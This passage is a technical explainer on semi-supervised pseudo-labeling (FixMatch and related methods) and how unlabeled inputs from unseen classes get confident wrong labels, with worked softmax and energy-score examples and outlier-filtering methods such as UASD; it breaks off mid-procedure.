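# Confidence-thresholded pseudo-labeling when unlabeled data contains unseen classes

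## Confidence thresholds and the assumption that every class is known

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small set of labeled examples and a larger set of unlabeled ones. It matters because labels usually cost far more than the data itself. A million photographs are easy to collect, but a person has to look at each one to label it, and for some material, such as medical scans, that person has to be a specialist. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) describes the aim as a predictor more accurate than the labeled examples alone would have produced. The natural comparison is therefore with the labeled-only baseline, which is the same model trained on only the labeled examples.

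A standard test case uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, six of animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse) and four of vehicles (airplane, car, ship, truck). Suppose somebody labels a few hundred photographs from each animal class to train a classifier for those six classes. The unlabeled photographs include both animals and vehicles, and nobody has marked which are which.

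Researchers fill the unlabeled pool in two ways. Oliver and colleagues labeled 400 images per species and drew the unlabeled images from four classes at a time. *Fix-A-Step* (2022) describes this pool as starting with deer, dogs, frogs and horses. Airplanes then replace the deer, and cars replace the dogs, so each step both adds vehicles and removes useful animals. In *OpenMatch*, Saito, Kim and Saenko (2021) put all ten classes into the pool at once. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so roughly two in five of their unlabeled images show a vehicle.

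### Softmax, confidence and pseudo-labels

A neural network that classifies six species first computes six scores, one per species, of any size and sign. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes, class $k$ gets

$$\text{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Each result lies between 0 and 1, and they add up to 1. The largest is the model's confidence. Because of the exponential, a modest change in one score can change the confidence a lot. If a photograph scores 5 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for each of the other four species, the confidence is 0.93. If the dog score rises to 6, the confidence rises to 0.97.

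A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigns to an unlabeled input, used as a training target. Training on a wrong pseudo-label reinforces the mistake that produced it, an effect called confirmation bias. To limit this, researchers usually set a confidence threshold and leave pseudo-labels that fall below it out of training. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) traces the general idea of pseudo-labeling to papers from 1965 and 1975, and the version with a confidence threshold to a 2013 paper by Dong-Hyun Lee.

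### How FixMatch works

FixMatch, Sohn and colleagues' method, combines the threshold with consistency, the idea that a model should give the same answer for two altered versions of one image. A training step on a single unlabeled image works as follows.

1. The program makes a lightly altered copy. It mirrors the photograph half of the time and shifts it by up to 12.5% in each direction.
2. The model computes class probabilities for that copy.
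3. If the highest probability reaches 0.95, the class that has it becomes the pseudo-label. If not, the photograph adds nothing to this step, though it may pass later in training.
4. The program makes a heavily altered copy of the same photograph, with random distortions (of colour or contrast, for example) and a blanked-out patch.
5. The model computes class probabilities for the heavy copy, and training moves them towards the pseudo-label.

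Treating the two copies differently is essential. When Sohn and colleagues took the pseudo-label from a heavily altered copy, training diverged early. When they trained on a lightly altered copy instead of a heavily altered one, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

The quantity that FixMatch minimises has a labeled part $\ell_s$ and an unlabeled part $\ell_u$:

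$$\ell_s = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} H\big(y_b,\; p(\alpha(x_b))\big)$$

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\mu B} \sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big(\max(q_b) \ge \tau\big)\; H\big(\hat{q}_b,\; p(\mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

$$\ell = \ell_s + \lambda_u \, \ell_u$$

Here $x_b$ is a labeled image, $y_b$ is its true label and $u_b$ is an unlabeled image. The functions $\alpha$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the light and heavy alterations, and $p(\cdot)$ is the model's list of softmax probabilities for an image. For an unlabeled image, $q_b = p(\alpha(u_b))$ is the prediction on the light copy, and the pseudo-label $\hat{q}_b$ is the class with the largest entry in $q_b$. The confidence threshold is $\tau$. The bracket with the bold 1 equals 1 if the confidence reaches $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, so images below the threshold add nothing to the sum. $H$ is the cross-entropy, which for a single target class is minus the natural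 logarithm of the probability given to that class. If the pseudo-label is "dog" and the model gives the heavy copy a dog probability of 0.40, the image adds 0.92 to the sum; at 0.90 it would add 0.11.

Each step uses $B = 64$ labeled images and $\mu = 7$ times as many unlabeled ones, or 448, and the unlabeled part of the loss has weight $\lambda_u = 1$. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, Sohn and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 and a weight of 10. The unlabeled sum is always divided by 448, regardless of how many images pass the threshold. Few pass early in training, so the labeled images dominate at first, and the unlabeled part gains influence as confidence grows. Sohn and colleagues suggest that this is why FixMatch does not need the schedule that earlier methods used to raise the unlabeled weight.

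With 250 labels on ordinary CIFAR-10, where all ten classes have labels, FixMatch reached an average error of 5.07%. The labeled-only baseline, with the same heavy alterations, had 41.92%. Sohn and colleagues also varied the threshold on one such set of 250 labels and measured the state of the pseudo-labels at the end of training:

| Threshold | Unlabeled images that pass | Wrong pseudo-labels among them | Test error |
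|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 5.40% | 5.87% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

A higher threshold gives fewer but cleaner pseudo-labels, and 0.95 gave the best result. The second column shows that the threshold rejected fewer than one image in fifty by the end of training. This did no harm because every image in the pool belonged to one of the ten labeled classes, so a wrong pseudo-label could only confuse one of those classes with another. In the six-species task, any pseudo-label given to a truck is wrong. If two fifths of the images that pass the threshold are vehicles, at least two fifths of the accepted pseudo-labels are wrong, however accurately the model classifies the animals.

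Later methods kept the confidence threshold but changed how it is set. FlexMatch uses a separate threshold for each class, and FreeMatch adapts its thresholds during training. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, still call a confidence threshold the "predominant approach". In their runs on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, FixMatch had an error of 53.19% and FreeMatch 38.08% with one label per class. On an easier collection with ten labels per class, the two had about the same error.

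Jiang and colleagues focus mainly on the images that the threshold rejects. These tend to lie near the border between two classes, where a classifier has the most to learn. When they corrected the pseudo-labels of selected rejects and returned them to training, error fell in all 30 comparisons, by 1.49 percentage points on average. A low-confidence image may therefore belong to an unseen class, such as vehicles, or it may be an oddly posed cat that would be valuable for training.

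### The assumption and why it fails

FixMatch and its relatives assume that every unlabeled input belongs to a seen class, one with examples in the labeled set. In the notation of *Open-World Semi-Supervised Learning* (Cao, Brbić and Leskovec, 2021), the assumption is $\mathcal{C}_l = \mathcal{C}_u$, where $\mathcal{C}_l$ is the set of classes in the labeled data and $\mathcal{C}_u$ the set in the unlabeled data. The failure that matters here is when $\mathcal{C}_u$ contains unseen classes, which have no labeled examples. Nothing in the FixMatch loss detects this. If the lightly augmented copy of a truck image gets a horse probability of 0.96, the image's term counts toward the loss, just as a horse's would. Such a score is quite possible because softmax divides all the probability among the six animal classes.

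The assumption comes partly from the way researchers build their tests. Oliver and colleagues describe the usual practice of taking a fully labeled collection and discarding most of the labels, so every image in the resulting "unlabeled" pool belongs to a seen class. Data that never had labels may contain other classes. Oliver and colleagues give the example of a classifier for ten people's faces, with a few pictures of each person and a large unlabeled set of random faces, hardly any of which will belong to those ten people. Cao and colleagues mention biologists who have labeled the known cell types and then turn to a new tissue, where unknown types may occur.

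A more basic reason is that removing unseen classes from a pool would require someone to check whether each item belongs, which is most of the labor that semi-supervised learning was supposed to save.

Two collections of nature photographs suggest that unseen classes can make up most of an unlabeled pool. *The Semi-Supervised iNaturalist-Aves Challenge at FGVC7 Workshop* (2021) provides 3,959 labeled training photographs of 200 bird species. Its unlabeled pool has 26,640 photographs of the same species and 122,208 of 800 other species, so 82% of the pool belongs to unseen classes. A fungus collection in *A Realistic Evaluation of Semi-Supervised Learning for Fine-Grained Classification* (2021) has 13,166 unlabeled images from seen classes and 64,871 from unseen ones. The organisers chose these proportions, so the share of unseen classes in a real project might be smaller or larger.

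Researchers already know about this problem, but the assumption persists. Yuan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers*, still list it as typical of semi-supervised methods, and Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, write that it "rarely holds" in deployment. A method can still work when the assumption is violated. Sohn and colleagues tested FixMatch on STL-10, whose unlabeled images include other classes, and it still cut the error from 19.86% to 5.17%. But in the six-species task, Oliver and colleagues found that unlabeled data could make older methods perform worse than training on the labeled data alone.

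### Inliers, near outliers and far outliers

An unlabeled input is an inlier if it belongs to a seen class and an outlier if it does not. Open-set semi-supervised learning is learning from labeled data and an unlabeled pool that contains outliers. Whether a given input is an outlier depends only on the label set, so a photograph of a truck is an outlier for the six-species classifier but an inlier for a vehicle classifier.

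A near outlier resembles one of the seen classes, as a wolf resembles a dog (the example in *Vision Also You Need*, 2026), while a far outlier, such as the truck, resembles none of them. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for outlier detection, defines the terms differently, using "far" only for images that differ from the training data in kind of picture as well as in class. By that definition, a CIFAR-10 truck might count as near, since its image comes from the same collection as the animal images and matches them in size and style.

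How near the outliers are to the known classes affects how well a test result generalizes. The outliers in the bird collection are all birds, so most are near, while those in the six-species task are all vehicles. When Saito and colleagues divided the CIFAR-100 classes into seen and unseen, they kept each group of related classes on the same side, which removed many of the nearest outliers from the test.

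### Three goals and two measures

When the pool contains outliers, a method can have three different goals. The first is to classify the seen classes well, so that a dog is labeled as a dog. The second is to detect outliers, so that a truck is labeled as none of the six animals. The third is to discover new classes by sorting the vehicles into groups that match airplanes, cars, ships and trucks, without any labels for those classes. Cao and colleagues call the combination of the first and third goals open-world semi-supervised learning. Work on the open-set problem generally pursues only the first two.

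The measure for the first goal is seen-class accuracy, the share of correct answers on test inputs that all belong to seen classes. (Many papers report the error rate, which is 100% minus the accuracy.) This test contains no outliers, so calling every truck a horse lowers a model's accuracy only if training on mislabeled trucks has made it worse at recognising horses.

Detection needs an outlier score, which ranks inputs by how likely they are to be outliers. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used the simplest candidate, low softmax confidence, and evaluated it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher score than a random inlier. An uninformative score gives 50% and a perfect one gives 100%.

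If the outlier score is 1 minus the confidence, and three vehicles score 0.40, 0.20 and 0.04 while two animals score 0.10 and 0.02, the vehicle has the higher score in five of the six vehicle-animal pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. But a confidence threshold of 0.95 would accept the third vehicle, which has a confidence of 0.96, and reject the first animal, which has a confidence of 0.90. The AUROC measures how well the scores rank vehicles above animals, but it doesn't show where to set the threshold.

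AUROC also doesn't account for how common outliers are, a weakness that Hendrycks and Gimpel point out. If a detector with a fixed cut-off rejected 90% of outliers and 10% of inliers, a pool that was 40% outliers would be about 7% outliers after filtering. The bird pool would still be 34% outliers, even though the detector and its AUROC would be the same.

One measure can improve while the other worsens. With 100 labels per species and all ten classes in the pool, Saito and colleagues found that FixMatch lowered the seen-class error from the labeled-only baseline's 30.5% to 29.8%. But the AUROC, which they obtained by adding the same kind of outlier detector to both models, fell from 64.7% to 60.4%.

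Researchers have addressed the problem in three ways. The first is to remove the outliers by detecting probable ones and suppressing their influence on training, which *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) describes as the major trend. The second is to weight the unlabeled inputs so that harmful ones count for little. This serves the goal set out in *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments* (2024) of performing satisfactorily whatever is wrong with the unlabeled data. The third is to train on the outliers with a target that suits them better than a seen class, such as a single extra class for everything unseen.

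## How inputs from unseen classes receive confident wrong labels

An animal classifier often labels an image of a truck with enough confidence to pass the threshold, so the truck enters training with an animal label. This happens because softmax only compares the seen classes with one another. An image that belongs to none of them can still get high confidence if it matches one much better than the rest.

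### Softmax ranks the seen classes

Suppose a photograph gets a raw score (logit) of 6 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for each of the other four species. The exponentials of these scores are 403.4, 2.7 and four ones, which add up to 410.1, so the confidence for dog is 403.4/410.1, or 0.984. This passes the 0.95 threshold, so the photograph is used in training with the label "dog".

Now subtract 3 from every logit, which leaves 3, −2 and four values of −3. Each exponential shrinks by the same factor of about 20, the factor cancels in the division, and the confidence is still 0.984. The match with every species has become weaker, dog included, yet the label passes just as easily. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the largest exponential shows why:

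$$\max_k \, \text{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j - z_{\max}}}$$

Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between the largest logit $z_{\max}$ and the others. With six classes, an input whose largest logit exceeds each of the other five by 4.6 passes a threshold of 0.95, whether that logit is 10 or −10.

Bae, Kim and Do (2025), in *CaliMatch*, put the same point in terms of probability. A softmax output is the probability of a class *given that the input is an inlier*. The probability that matters for a pseudo-label has a second factor:

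$$P(\text{dog} \mid x) = P(\text{dog} \mid x, \text{inlier}) \times P(\text{inlier} \mid x)$$

If an image has a 0.984 probability of showing a dog given that it shows one of the six species, and a 30% chance of showing any of the six, the chance that it shows a dog is about 0.30. FixMatch compares only the 0.984 with the threshold, which amounts to assuming that the image is certain to show one of the six species.

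### Maximum softmax probability and the energy score

Subtracting 3 does change the overall level of the logits. A common way to measure that level is the log-sum-exp, the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by. In the example it falls from 6.02 to 3.02. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed its negative as an outlier score, which they call the energy:

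$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

An input with higher energy is more likely to be an outlier. The two versions of the photograph have energies of −6.02 and −3.02, so energy can distinguish them even though confidence cannot. The logarithm of the confidence equals $z_{\max} + E(x)$. Inliers tend to have a higher $z_{\max}$ and a lower energy than outliers, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between the groups.

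Liu and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 classifier that had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number from the SVHN dataset. The negative energies for the same two images were 11.19 and 7.11.

The older outlier score is maximum softmax probability, the classifier's confidence in its top class, with low values marking likely outliers. It can separate outliers from familiar inputs even when both receive high confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, but the AUROC was still 90% because real digits usually scored higher. The ranking is less reliable when the outliers resemble the training data. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text had an average confidence of 93% on weblogs, with an AUROC of only 61%.

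The energy score separates outliers from inliers better than confidence on average, but not on every dataset. Liu and colleagues tested both scores on a fully trained CIFAR-10 classifier with six collections of outliers, setting the cut-off to keep 95% of the inliers. On average, 51% of the outliers passed the cut-off with confidence and 33% with energy. The average AUROC, which covers all possible cut-offs, was only slightly higher with energy (91.9%) than with confidence (90.9%), and it was lower with energy on house numbers and photographs of textures.

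One reason for caution is that ordinary training does not fix the level of the logits. The cross-entropy loss depends only on softmax probabilities, so adding 3 to every logit of a training image leaves its loss unchanged. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) proposes an explanation for why the level still carries information, as a by-product of training. The last layer of a network computes the logits from a list of numbers called features, and training pushes the features of inliers away from zero as it separates the classes. It does not push the features of outliers in this way, so they tend to stay closer to zero. Halving the features roughly halves the logits. In the example, the logits would become 3, 0.5 and four zeros, with a confidence of 0.78 and a log-sum-exp of 3.25. Features closer to zero therefore lower both scores, which helps explain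 why confidence carries some information about membership even though its formula has no term for it.

### High confidence far from the training data

Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of such a network approaches 1 along almost any straight line away from the origin of the input space.

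The proof is short. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and come back to it later, and since there are only finitely many, it must eventually stay in one for good. In that last region the logit of class $k$ is

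$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The class with the largest $\langle v_k, x \rangle$ pulls ahead, and its lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$. If it leads each of five rivals by 0.5, the confidence is 0.25. Ten times further out the lead is about 5 and the confidence is 0.97. The log-sum-exp also grows without limit whenever the winning slope is positive, so the energy score can fail in the same place.

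The theorem requires the network to be piecewise linear up to its logits, as ReLU networks are. It also requires that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in the region concerned, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Finally, inputs must be able to grow without bound, so the theorem does not directly apply to photographs, whose pixel values lie between fixed limits. The construction behind the theorem still worked on images. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then forced the pixels back into the permitted range. Of the resulting images, 99.9% still had a confidence above 95%.

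Hein and colleagues also proved that a network built from radial basis functions, whose response fades with distance from the training examples, approaches equal probabilities for all classes far from those examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a ReLU network and proves that this class dominates far from the data.

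Such remedies matter less for a pool of photographs, because a truck is not far away in the theorem's sense. Its pixels have the same range as a horse's, and the picture has the same kinds of edges and backgrounds. Hein and colleagues' own remedy shows the difference. They trained a second CIFAR-10 classifier to give equal probabilities to noise images, including noise altered to raise its confidence, and compared average confidences:

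| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (inliers) | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.764 |

The noise training nearly eliminated confidence on noise and sharply reduced it on house numbers. It did not change confidence on CIFAR-100, whose classes include wolves and buses and whose images look much like CIFAR-10's.

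### Near outliers share features with seen classes

A network trained on six species learns features that tell those species apart. For example, a certain kind of muzzle and fur may separate dogs from frogs and birds. Training does not reward the network for learning what distinguishes wolves from dogs, because the labeled set contains no wolves. A wolf has the same kind of muzzle and fur, so the dog logit rises much as it does for a dog, and the other five stay low. Both the gaps between the logits and their level then look normal, so the energy score is no better than confidence at detecting that the wolf is from an unseen class.

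In 2022 Dietterich and Guyer proposed a general version of this account, the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that classifiers recognise outliers mainly by the absence of familiar features and hardly at all by the presence of new ones. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) supports it with experiments that varied how familiar the outliers were. For example, resized outlier images shared more features with CIFAR-10 than cropped ones did, and they were harder to detect. Liu and colleagues' results on scene photographs show the same pattern. With confidence as the score, 31% of the cropped scenes went undetected, compared with 52% of the resized ones.

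If the hypothesis is right, the errors on near outliers are systematic. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors based only on familiar features will consistently miss an anomaly whose novelty lies in features the network does not encode. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a related objection to detectors built on a classifier's features or logits. They test whether the features are unusual or the prediction is unconfident, and an outlier need not be either. (How far this limits every possible detector is a question for a later section.)

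In *SSB*, Fan, Kukleva and colleagues (2023) found strong visual similarities between the outliers that got confident pseudo-labels in their runs and the classes assigned to them. They treat such images as useful variations on the seen classes. Labeling a wolf as a dog may thus do less damage to the dog class than labeling a truck as a dog, although it makes wolves harder to detect as outliers.

### How one accepted label leads to more

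Pseudo-labeling trains the classifier on its own labels, so the classifier does not stay fixed, as this section has assumed so far. This training changes the classifier's confidence on every image that resembles the accepted ones.

Suppose images of two similar trucks get horse confidences of 0.96 and 0.93, so only the first passes the 0.95 threshold. FixMatch labels it "horse" and trains on a heavily altered copy, whose horse probability might be just 0.40. The gradient pushes up that copy's horse logit in proportion to 1 minus this probability, here 0.60, so the push is strong even though the lightly altered copy already had a confidence of 0.96. This training changes weights that the model uses for both images, so the second truck's horse logit rises as well. If its other five logits are equal, its horse logit needs to gain only 0.36 on them to reach a confidence of 0.95. The second truck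 then passes in a later step, and training on it raises the horse logits of other similar images.

When the model mistakes an unlabeled cat for a dog, training on labeled cats counteracts the error because they share features with the mislabeled one. If it mistakes a truck for a dog, there are no labeled trucks to provide that correction, so training on the labeled images counteracts the error only where it also worsens the classification of animals.

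Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured this loop, called confirmation bias, on unlabeled data without outliers. The model's wrong predictions became much more certain as training went on, as measured by how far they were from an even spread over the classes. With 500 labels on CIFAR-10, plain pseudo-labeling had an error of 52.4%. Putting at least 16 labeled images in every batch of 100 reduced the error to 35.1%. Mixup alone, which discourages extreme confidence by training on blends of two images and their labels, reduced it to 32.1%. Using both reduced it to 13.7%.

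Arazo and colleagues used soft pseudo-labels (the full list of class probabilities) and no confidence threshold, so their figures do not apply to FixMatch. Their success with extra labeled images still suggests that frequent correct examples weaken the feedback loop, but an unseen class has no labeled examples to add.

In *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026) measured the effect on outliers themselves, using photographs of plants and animals arranged in a tree of categories and a threshold of 0.95. Each pseudo-label names a branch of the tree, so an outlier's label is correct if that branch contains it. For an unseen species of finch, "bird" would be correct and the name of a seen finch species would be wrong. The researchers logged when each image first got each label. In the categories they plotted, most of the correct labels came early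 in training, while overly specific ones came later, in distinct waves. The share of outliers' labels that were correct fell as training continued.

Wallin and colleagues then blocked new labels for a category once its first wave had passed, and the share no longer declined. This is better evidence for a loop than the decline alone, because it shows that labels accepted late were causing the decline. The effect appeared even though the image features came from a separate, frozen network, so retraining the final layers was enough to produce it. The six-species task has no broad branch to fall back on, so every label on an outlier is wrong from the start, and the loop can only add more wrong labels.

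Pseudo-labeling pulls outliers towards the seen classes, so it should also make them harder to detect with outlier scores. *Improving Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning with Self-Supervision* (2023) trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and varied the share of outliers, taken from CIFAR-100, in the unlabeled pool. The AUROC of the energy score dropped quickly as their share rose, but seen-class accuracy did not fall significantly until outliers made up about 40% of the pool.

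A model can assign far outliers to very few classes. In *C-Score*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave FixMatch 40 labeled and 50,000 unlabeled CIFAR-10 images, then added 50,000 outliers. They averaged the predicted probabilities over the unlabeled images and measured how far the average was from an even split over the ten classes, where 0 is perfectly even. The distance was 0.14 without outliers, 0.23 with CIFAR-100 and 0.55 with house numbers. If the inliers were evenly spread, it would be 0.63 with every outlier in one class and 0.38 with the outliers split between two. Most of the house numbers therefore probably went to one or two classes, though the distance varied a good deal between runs. Because the average includes the outliers, it would become less even even if the model still classified every inlier correctly, and seen-class accuracy hardly changed (71.3% without outliers, 70.5%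 with house numbers). Chen, Fu and colleagues nevertheless interpret the rise as hidden damage to the model.

### Why the share of outliers matters

The number of wrong labels accepted depends on both the classifier and the proportion of outliers in the pool. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 unlabeled images, 90% of inliers pass the threshold, 98% of those get the right label, and 20% of outliers pass.

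If half the pool consists of outliers, 4,500 of the 5,000 inliers pass and 4,410 of them have the right label. Another 1,000 outliers pass, all with wrong labels. The model then trains on 5,500 pseudo-labels, of which 80% are right. Changing only the share of outliers gives:

| Outliers in the pool | Inliers that pass | Correct labels | Outliers that pass | Correct share of accepted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
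| 0% | 9,000 | 8,820 | 0 | 98% |
| 20% | 7,200 | 7,056 | 400 | 93% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 4,410 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 80% | 1,800 | 1,764 | 1,600 | 52% |

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of outliers, $r_{\text{in}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}$ the shares of inliers and outliers that pass, and $a$ the accuracy on accepted inliers, the correct share is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\, r_{\text{in}}\, a}{(1-\pi)\, r_{\text{in}} + \pi\, r_{\text{out}}}$$

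The classifier is equally good in all four rows. On held-out labeled images, 98% of its confident predictions would be correct in every row, because labeled images are all inliers. At these rates, the bird collection described earlier, with outliers making up 82% of its pool, would have slightly more wrong labels than right ones.

The loop raises $r_{\text{out}}$ during training, so a larger share of the accepted pseudo-labels is wrong. If the share of outliers that pass the threshold grows from 20% to 40% in the half-and-half pool, and nothing else changes, the share of accepted pseudo-labels that are correct falls from 80% to 68%.

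### What a higher threshold gains and costs

Raising the threshold reduces both pass rates, and the benefit depends on which falls faster. Suppose a stricter threshold in the half-and-half pool lets through 70% of inliers, with 99% of their labels right, and 10% of outliers. The model now accepts 4,000 labels, of which 3,465 are correct. The correct share rises from 80% to 87%, but the model gets 945 fewer correct labels. In a pool with 80% outliers, the correct share rises from 52% to 63%.

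Near outliers are harder to filter out because their confidences overlap with those of the inliers. If the same threshold lets through 16% of the outliers, the correct share in the half-outlier pool is 81%, hardly better than before, and the threshold still discards the 945 correct labels. In the pool with 80% outliers, the correct share stays at 52%.

Even without outliers, raising the threshold can discard more correct labels than wrong ones. In the threshold test described earlier, Sohn and colleagues raised it from 0.95 to 0.99 and lost about three correct labels for every wrong one they removed.

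The inliers that a stricter filter discards tend to be difficult ones, like the oddly posed cat, and Chen, Shao and colleagues warn that losing them can keep the model from learning their features. A wolf that looks exactly like a typical dog can still be labeled a dog with 0.99 confidence and pass the filter.

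## The case for detecting and removing unseen-class inputs

A photograph of a truck has no correct label among the six animal species, so supporters of removal would keep it out of the pseudo-label loss altogether. In FixMatch, this means adding a second gate $g(u_b)$, equal to 1 if a detector passes the image and 0 if it rejects it:

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\mu B} \sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} g(u_b)\; \mathbb{1}\big(\max(q_b) \ge \tau\big)\; H\big(\hat{q}_b,\; p(\mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

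If the gate works, the only images that reach the confidence threshold show one of the six species, which is the case the threshold was designed for.

The gate also has to let inliers through. In *Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Distribution Mismatch*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) aim both to limit the harm from irrelevant images and to get as much as possible out of relevant ones. A gate that rejected everything would fully meet the first aim but reduce training to the labeled-only baseline.

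In *Multi-Task Curriculum Framework for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, Yu, Ikami and colleagues (2020) measured how much removing unseen-class inputs can help. They used MixMatch, a predecessor of FixMatch that guesses labels for unlabeled images and trains on blends of labeled and unlabeled ones. With 250 labels across the ten CIFAR-10 classes and 44,750 unlabeled images from the same classes, MixMatch's error was 12.4%. Adding 10,000 photographs of scenes such as rooms and buildings to the unlabeled images raised the error to 23.7%. With their filter, it was 13.4%, so filtering removed about nine tenths of the increase.

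### Filtering by averaged confidence

The method of Chen, Zhu and colleagues, uncertainty-aware self-distillation (UASD), still relies on softmax confidence, but averages it over training. At epoch $t$ it takes the mean of the predictions that the network made for an image at all earlier epochs:

$$q_t(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{j=0}^{t-1} p(y \mid x; \theta_j)$$

Here $\theta_j$ stands for the network's weights at epoch $j$. The filter compares the largest entry of $q_t$ with a threshold.

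Suppose the model switches between labeling a truck as a horse and as a deer, and its horse probability over four epochs is 0.96, 0.04, 0.90 and 0.10. The model is at least 90% confident in its label at every epoch, but the averaged confidence is only about 0.50. A real horse with probabilities of 0.70, 0.85, 0.93 and 0.96 averages 0.86. Averaging therefore catches outliers whose wrong label changes during training, but not a truck that the model confidently labels a horse at every epoch.

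The threshold is the mean of the averaged confidences on held-out images of seen classes. It is recomputed every epoch because the model's confidence rises as it learns. This threshold is strict, since many inliers will fall below the mean for inliers. When Yu and colleagues added the filter to MixMatch with 250 labels, it kept only about two thirds of the inliers (64% and 66% with two sets of outliers), but about 97% of the images it kept were inliers.

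UASD also uses the averaged class probabilities $q_t$, instead of a single class, as the target for each image that passes the filter. A truck that gets through therefore trains the model towards "half horse, half deer". The weight of this unlabeled loss rises from zero over the first 200,000 of 500,000 training steps.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested UASD on the six species with 400 labels each, drawing the pool from four classes at a time as Oliver and colleagues had done. The labeled-only baseline had an error of 23.8%. Removing parts of the method gave these errors:

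| Unseen classes among the four in the pool | Full UASD | Without the filter | With single-class targets | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.6% | 21.2% | 21.8% | 23.5% |
| 2 | 22.0% | 22.6% | 24.7% | 25.8% |
| 4 | 22.6% | 23.1% | 25.5% | 27.4% |

The filter lowers the error by only about half a point when the targets are soft, and by one to two points when they are not. It helps even in the first row, which has no outliers, so some of its benefit must come from excluding uncertain inliers. The pool in the last row contains only vehicles, and a perfect filter would remove everything and leave the error at the baseline's 23.8%. UASD got 22.6%, so the soft targets seem to help even on vehicles.

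The gains were larger on collections with more classes. With 100 labels for each of 50 CIFAR-100 classes, and a pool in which half of the classes were unseen, UASD lowered the error from the baseline's 39.8% to 35.9%, while plain pseudo-labeling raised it to 43.3%. In a similar test on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, UASD lowered the error from 61.6% to 57.2%. In a third test, the labeled data came from all of CIFAR-100 and the pool was TinyImageNet, where 86.5% of the classes were unseen. UASD lowered the error there from 48.3% to 42.8%. But a rival method that averages the network's weights and filters nothing lowered the error to 37.7% in the first test, achieving more than half of UASD's improvement.

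A year later, Saito and colleagues left UASD out of their comparisons. Their model trained only on labeled data, with the same 400 labels per species, had an error of 20.0%, lower than any error reported for UASD.

### Learning an outlier score from the pool

UASD takes its outlier score from a classifier that was never trained to separate animals from vehicles. With few labels, such scores can be little better than chance. Using 250 CIFAR-10 labels, Yu and colleagues measured an AUROC for softmax confidence of 51% on outliers from TinyImageNet and 54% on scenes. They instead train a detector on the pool itself, without labels marking which inputs are outliers.

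The network gets an extra output $s(x)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate that $x$ is an outlier. Training then runs as follows.

1. Every labeled image starts with a target of 0 and every unlabeled image with a target of 1. The second group of targets is wrong for all the inliers in the pool.
2. The network trains to match these targets with a two-way cross-entropy loss.
3. From the tenth epoch on, the network's own output replaces the target of each unlabeled image after every epoch.
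4. After 100 epochs the network also starts learning to classify, using the labeled images and those unlabeled ones whose outlier score is low.

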